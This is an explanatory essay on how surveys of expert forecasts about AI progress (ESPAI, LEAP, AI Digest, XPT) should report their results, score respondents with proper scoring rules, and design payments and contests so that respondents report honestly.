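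Adamczewski's charts replace the confidence band with a shaded area that covers the middle half of the respondents' curves. He tried wider areas, but the middle 95% filled almost the entire chart. Some of that spread comes from the question format, because respondents who answered in different formats gave systematically different forecasts. Plotting each format separately would show how much of the spread comes from the format.

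LEAP also publishes the medians of the experts' 25% and 75% quantiles, which are easy to misread as a typical expert's range. Suppose three people give ranges of 10 to 12, 0 to 14 and 12 to 30 points. The median lower end is 10 and the median upper end is 14, a range 4 points wide. But the three people's ranges are 2, 14 and 18 points wide, so the median width is 14. Murphy and colleagues warn against reading the two medians as a typical range and plan to report the gap between each person's own quantiles.

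### One date or two?

Adamczewski's main forecast combines the answers about HLMI and FAOL into one estimate of when machines will be able to do all human work.

| 2023 ESPAI | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His 50% date for FAOL differs slightly from the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

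He pools the two because he considers them versions of the same question, and because papers that cite the survey mostly give only the HLMI date. The second reason rests on little evidence, since only seven of the 20 papers he checked gave either date.

One reason to doubt the pooled result is that its 80% date, 2103, is earlier than either group's. Averaging the two groups' probabilities could not produce this, because both curves are still below 80% in that year. The early date must come almost entirely from the switch to medians, the change Adamczewski is least sure of. A reader who sees only the pooled dates would think researchers are more certain than either set of answers suggests.

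The choice of weights is another problem. More people answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to make the two count equally. Any other weights would give different dates, and there is no evidence about which weights are right. Until someone explains the gap between the two sets of answers, the pooled date is best reported as an extra line below the two separate ones.

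His advice on wording is sounder. He recommends always giving at least two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, and describing how far apart individual experts are. For example, a quarter of the pooled respondents gave less than a 1% chance to full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. His shortest suggestion, that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, is too brief. It omits the 60% chance the curve gives this period and the 20% chance of an earlier date, which matters most to anyone preparing for full automation.

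### Rewriting a headline

For every forecast, a survey report should print:

1. the exact question, its conditions and the number of people who answered it
2. the low, middle and high quantiles of the combined curve, and the method of combining
3. the middle half of the respondents' own medians
4. the probability of any outcome that would change a decision, with the range of individual answers
5. the results for each format or version of the question, if they differ.

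These figures would let a journalist improve on headlines such as the one on ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, which promises the year in which researchers predict AI will take control. The year is 2047, the 50% date for HLMI. The article itself is more careful. It mentions the 50%, gives the later date for full automation and points out that 2047 is not a forecast of AI taking control. Many people will see only the headline, which could have read:

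> In 2023, AI researchers' combined forecasts put the chance that machines will outperform people at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Opinions varied widely. Among researchers who gave a probability for 2043, about one in seven said 4% or less and about one in seven said 75% or more. The combined forecast for machines that could do every occupation reached 50% only in 2116.

The new version is longer, but it says what the machines would be able to do, how likely that is and how much the researchers disagree.

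When the forecast is a quantity, the headline should also state the size of the change. If A and B were the whole panel in the invented survey, "Forecasters expect a gain of 16 points" would become:

> The two forecasters' combined median forecast is that the best ECI score will rise by 16 points over the next year, compared with a recent trend of 14 points a year. Together, they give about an 80% chance of a gain between 11 and 21 points. They disagree about how likely a much larger gain is. One gives a 26% chance of a gain of 20 points or more, and the other gives 0.5%.

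The Forecasting Research Institute could write a similar summary of LEAP's time-horizon forecasts by adding the quartiles to the medians it published.

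## Scoring forecasts and rewarding accuracy

Once the outcome is known, a survey team can evaluate each respondent's forecast with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a single number. The team should choose the rule before the survey opens and tell respondents what it is, because some rules give people a reason to report something other than what they believe.

### Rules that reward honest answers

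A scoring rule is proper if a respondent can expect her best score, given her beliefs, by reporting those beliefs. It is strictly proper if she would expect a worse score from any other answer. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces such rules to meteorologists in the 1950s, who wanted honest weather forecasts and a way to compare forecasters.

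The most obvious scoring rule counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then scores each respondent by the gap between that number and her stated probability. This rule isn't proper. The invented respondent A believes a gain of at least 20 ECI points has a 26% chance. If A reports 26%, the expected gap is 0.26 × 0.74 + 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.38. If A reports 0%, the expected gap is only 0.26, so the rule rewards A for denying that a large gain is possible.

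Squaring the gap solves the problem. With p for the stated probability and x for the outcome (1 or 0), the Brier score is:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A respondent who believes the probability is b but states p can expect:

expected score = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

She can't change the second part, and the first is zero only if she states what she believes.

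If the gain does reach 20 points, A scores 0.55 and B, who gave it 0.5%, scores 0.99. A respondent who said one in a million would score 1.00, hardly worse than B. Log loss, which Adamczewski used to fit curves, is also strictly proper and separates these two clearly, giving B 5.3 and the other respondent 13.8. But anyone who rounded down to 0% would have an infinite loss, so a survey that uses log loss can't accept answers of 0% or 100%.

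### Scoring A and B

Quantiles need a different rule. With t for the stated probability, q for the respondent's quantile and y for the outcome, the quantile loss is:

loss = t × (y − q) if y is at or above q

loss = (1 − t) × (q − y) if y is below q

For a 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each point the outcome lands above the forecast and 0.1 for each point it lands below. A respondent who expects the outcome to exceed her number one time in ten has no reason to move it, because a small change in either direction would add as much expected penalty as it removes.

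| Gain | Respondent | Loss on 10% quantile | Loss on median | Loss on 90% quantile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 points | A (8, 16, 24) | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 22 points | B (14, 16, 18) | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| 16 points | A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 16 points | B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The losses on the two outer quantiles always add up to a tenth of the range's width, plus the distance by which the outcome misses the range. Whatever the outcome, the width of A's 16-point range therefore adds 1.6 to its loss, compared with 0.4 for B's 4-point range. This difference of 1.2 means B scores better than A for any gain between 12.8 and 19.2 points. For example, a gain of 19 points misses B's range, but B's total loss is still lower, at 2.9 compared with 3.1 for A.

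Even if A's curve were exactly right, B would get the better score about 39% of the time, when the gain landed between 12.8 and 19.2. Over ten independent questions of the same kind, B's chance of being ahead would fall to roughly 3%. But ten questions about AI in the same year are not independent, because a single breakthrough can raise all ten results.

Calibration takes even longer to establish. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time in the long run still has about a one-in-six chance of being right on at least eight out of ten questions.

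Quantile loss is in the units of the question, so a team can't add losses in ECI points to losses in dollars. It can first divide each loss by a typical year's variation in the quantity being forecast, as long as it fixes the divisor in advance. Witkowski and colleagues note that dividing by something that depends on the outcome, such as the total of everyone's scores, can again give forecasters an incentive to answer dishonestly.

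### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest's 2025 survey had 421 forecasters, mostly recruited through X and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. They expected much faster progress than ESPAI's respondents did. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of the year and the share of their optional 80% ranges that contained the outcome.

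| Quantity | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
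| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but revenue was nearly double the forecast. Forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. Some wrote that they expected companies to hesitate to publish high scores that made their models look dangerous, which may be why the forecasts were too low.

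The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to conclude much.

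Medians alone don't show whether respondents' ranges were well calibrated. On FrontierMath the median was within a point of the outcome, but almost a quarter of the ranges missed it. On SWE-bench Verified the median was 7 points too high, but only 13% of the ranges missed. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is close to the 80% that respondents claimed and far better than in most experiments on overprecision. This result is encouraging, but it is based on only seven outcomes and the minority of respondents who chose to give a range. (The hit rate for OSWorld may also predate Epoch AI's change to that result.) Respondents can also raise their hit rate by giving wider ranges, since a range from 0% to 100% can't miss. The analyst therefore needs a score that penalizes width, such as quantile loss, to tell whether the ranges were as narrow as respondents'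 knowledge allowed.

Good short-term scores are also weak evidence that a forecaster's long-term dates are right. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped create the survey, writes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that forecasters who were about right on benchmarks had a median HLMI date of 2030, which "naively" suggests that the world is on track for HLMI around then. But people with later HLMI dates forecast the benchmarks slightly better than people with earlier dates, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups forecast the next year's scores about equally well but disagreed about what those scores meant for HLMI.

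The 2026 edition closed on 25 January, and final scores will not be available until the end of the year. One participant, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, has been scoring her own forecasts in the meantime. She came third in the 2025 survey, and wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she revisits her qualitative forecasts for this year. She initially thought her forecast that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal was clearly wrong, but found the case more ambiguous on closer inspection.

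### Faults that appear only at scoring

The revenue question gave an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the baseline on the form. The same growth from the correct baseline would have given $21.8 billion, reducing the error by about half when measured in doublings. Epoch AI is right that the outdated baseline doesn't explain all of the error, but a leaderboard that ignores it penalizes forecasters for a mistake in the question.

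Several weeks after the survey opened, and after OpenAI announced its o3 model, the organisers raised the current scores listed for some benchmarks. The score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 had answered before o3 and 275 after it. On FrontierMath, the early group's median was about 30% below the outcome and the later group's was about 10% above it. The overall forecast of 40% was therefore nearly perfect because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. Publishing separate scores for the two groups would have made this obvious.

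The new FrontierMath baseline of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's, on which o3's best score was 18.7%. Respondents who estimated the year's gain from that baseline started more than 5 points too high.

The forecasts above RE-Bench's maximum score of 1.82 were certain to be wrong before the year began. A scoring rule penalizes such a mistake in the same way as a sincere forecast of very fast progress. The outcome was also flawed, because the winning score of 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro, covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and untested newer models might have done better.

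Each of these problems was on the form from early on, but none mattered until the organisers had to decide who had won. A designer can find many of them beforehand by inventing a plausible outcome and scoring a few made-up respondents against it.

### The 2016 ESPAI forecasts

ESPAI's forecasts of HLMI can't be scored yet, but its respondents also forecast narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech or folding laundry. Levermore (2023) checked 32 of these from the 2016 survey, using the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The forecasts implied that about 9 of the tasks would be feasible five and a half years later, and Levermore judged that 10 were.

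The Brier score was 0.21. To test whether the experts leaned one way, Levermore recalculated it as if every task had been forecast to take longer or less time:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every task comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
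| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

The experts evidently got the overall pace about right, but they were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving every task the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22, practically the same as the experts' score. The shuffled dates scored much worse, so the experts' ordering contained some information, but it barely made up for the tasks on which they were confidently wrong. Progress was faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

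The score is also sensitive to uncertain verdicts. Levermore estimates that the true number of feasible tasks is between 7 and 15, since many verdicts were a matter of judgement and companies may have achieved some tasks in private. Reversing one verdict, on whether AI could explain its own moves in a game, changes the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19.

### Can the old forecasts settle which format is better?

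Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers. The fixed-years answers gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and none of those dates had arrived by early 2023. The analysis therefore can't show which format was more accurate. Because the two formats produced different forecasts in ESPAI, that would be one of the most useful things to learn from scoring.

The ten-year date passed in the summer of 2026. ESPAI defines a task as feasible if a leading lab could complete it in less than a year, so Levermore waits a further year before judging, and by this method the comparison will be possible in 2027. It should be informative because the median 50% date was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 tasks. If those dates were calibrated, seven or eight of the 15 should be feasible, and by Levermore's count six already were in February 2023.

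The fixed-years format sometimes gave much lower probabilities. For writing a top-forty song, one of the 15 tasks, it gave 27.5% within ten years instead of 50%. Fifteen answers that low would have implied only about four successes, fewer than had already happened. But in a sample of ten tasks, Levermore found that the fixed-years format gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. A fair test has to use every task with answers in both formats.

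### Experts and superforecasters on AI benchmarks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity's survival, also included short-term questions. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of its 172 questions had outcomes. Both groups had given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

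| AI outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but these are hardly independent tests, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get every one wrong.

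Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example, though the superforecasters were less so. A forecaster's rank therefore depends heavily on which questions the organisers chose, and an overall score can hide a large error on the subject a reader cares about.

Two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than the typical individual in either group. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the extended trend. An ECI survey should therefore score its respondents against the recent trend of 14 points a year as well as against each other, because a panel that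 can't beat that trend over several years adds little to it.

The quarter of participants with the most accurate short-term forecasts did not consistently give higher or lower probabilities of existential catastrophe than the rest, so the results give no reason to favor either the higher or the lower estimates.

The choice of which resolved questions to include can change how accurate forecasters appear. A critic reported that the Metaculus community's AI forecasts had a Brier score of 0.237, barely better than answering 50% to every question. Metaculus replied that the figure came from a small subset of its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions on AI, and that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines over the full set.

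LEAP is too new to have a record of this kind. Early results on LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon suggest that its median experts have been too cautious, but a quarter of superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, compared with the median expert's 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the panellists who do best on such questions and find out what else they believe.

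### Paying for accuracy

With a proper scoring rule, a survey can tie payment directly to the score. Suppose the ECI survey pays each respondent $50 minus $5 for every point of quantile loss. After a gain of 22 points, A receives $27 and B receives $13. Nobody will agree to pay money back, so payments can't fall below zero. B would reach zero at a gain of about 24 points. Beyond that, a worse miss doesn't reduce B's payment, which makes narrow ranges more attractive than they should be. A larger base fee reduces this problem.

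Organisers often prefer one big prize, which is cheaper to administer and attracts more attention. Witkowski and colleagues explain how a single prize distorts forecasts. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and her only rival says 90%. If she honestly says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins if the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict basketball results described a similar strategy, in which he modelled what his competitors would submit and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

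Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty the single best strategy. Their remedy is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance. With two forecasters, and scores R₁ and R₂ on a scale where 1 is perfect (one minus the Brier score):

first forecaster's chance of winning = (1 + R₁ − R₂) / 2

In the example, her chance of winning is 50.5% if she says 80% and 49.4% if she says 95%. Honesty now gives her the better chance, but the difference is so small that few people would put in extra work for it. Skill counts for more if each of many questions has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries.

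Exaggeration does less harm to an average than to the individual forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Lichtendahl and others that, under certain assumptions, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts, because averages tend to be too cautious. But exaggerated forecasts still misrepresent how unsure respondents are, which is a problem if the survey is meant to report that uncertainty.

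The rules around a contest matter as well. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe several ways to improve a ranking without forecasting any better:

- If the ranking uses the average Brier score, people gain by skipping hard questions. Someone with an average of 0.16 should avoid any event whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly.
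- If points accumulate, people gain by copying the crowd on every question. One of the two, himself a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought this could take a newcomer into the top 100 within months.
- If only relative accuracy counts, people lose by sharing what they know. Most forecasts on the platform Good Judgment Open had blank comments.

A survey can avoid much of this by giving everyone the same questions and hiding other people's answers until it closes. The AI Digest survey lets people answer any subset, so its organisers have to make sure that skipping a question isn't an advantage. LEAP's organisers want written reasons, which are most useful when people share information freely, so they should be wary of large prizes for finishing first.

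### Scoring people against each other

No respondent will wait until 2047 to be paid for a forecast of HLMI. For questions about catastrophes, a bigger obstacle than the delay is that respondents can be paid only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares these questions to asking an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. The firm can pay for a good forecast only if it survives, so the employee's best answer is zero.

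Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and others proposed in 2021, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organisers divide respondents into groups and pay each group more the closer its median is to that of a reference group. If everyone regards the reference group's median as the best available estimate of the truth, respondents earn the most by trying to forecast accurately.

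Karger and colleagues tested this with 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten forecasting questions. Some received a flat payment, some were paid by a proper score, and some were paid by how well they predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. Lehmann reports that people paid to predict the superforecasters gave significantly more accurate answers than those paid a flat amount, and were about as accurate as those paid by a proper score. They also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the proper-score group. But they may have assumed that the superforecasters would be nearly right. Two groups of AI researchers predicting each other's HLMI dates would have less reason to assume that about each other.

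The main danger is that the method pays people to conform. Suppose a developer has seen an unreleased model and thinks fast progress has a 60% chance, but expects the reference group, which hasn't seen it, to say 20%. She earns the most by answering 20%, so the survey loses the information she was recruited to provide. Respondents can also coordinate. When Gao and others ran an experiment that paid people for matching each other's reports, participants soon settled on false answers that paid more, while people on a flat fee were more truthful.

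Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, tries to reward unpopular opinions that people sincerely hold. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how everyone else will answer. Part of her score depends on the accuracy of her predictions. The other part depends on whether her own answer is more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

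*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose when the average prediction was 25%. It is surprisingly common, and everyone who chose it scores ln 2, or 0.69. If the average prediction had been 75%, the same answer would score −0.41. (The average is a geometric mean.)

Honest answers tend to score well because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who expects HLMI by 2035 will probably predict more such answers than a sceptic will. She therefore expects her answer to be more common than the group's average prediction. A minority view can score well if it is more common than people predict.

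*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes two conditions, both identified by Prelec, under which the advantage of answering honestly shrinks towards zero. One is public information about how common each answer is, which ESPAI and LEAP provide whenever they publish their results. The other is people giving the same answer for different reasons, as LEAP's panellists often do, according to their written explanations. The method also works only for questions with a list of answers, so it can't score a full set of quantiles.

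Most experiments said to support the truth serum have tested only the effect of telling people that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining how the scoring worked. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it often works. In one study by Weaver and Prelec, people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings. People who really had to pay gave 44%, and those told that a truth-telling score would determine their reward said 47%. However, telling people that honesty earns the most may be false, because it is true only if everyone else is honest and the method's assumptions hold. An AI researcher could easily discover this by looking up the formula.

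After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend them yet. The more promising results come from simple versions. Atanasov and others found that scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved their judgements of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. Such scoring could eventually help with questions about very large capability gains.

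For now, a survey can use a proper scoring rule to pay respondents for forecasts whose outcomes will be known within a year or two, and pay a flat fee for beliefs about HLMI. To score respondents on the distant questions as well, the survey can separately ask them to predict the panel's median and base the reward only on that prediction. A respondent can then earn the full reward for predicting the consensus and still report that she disagrees with it.
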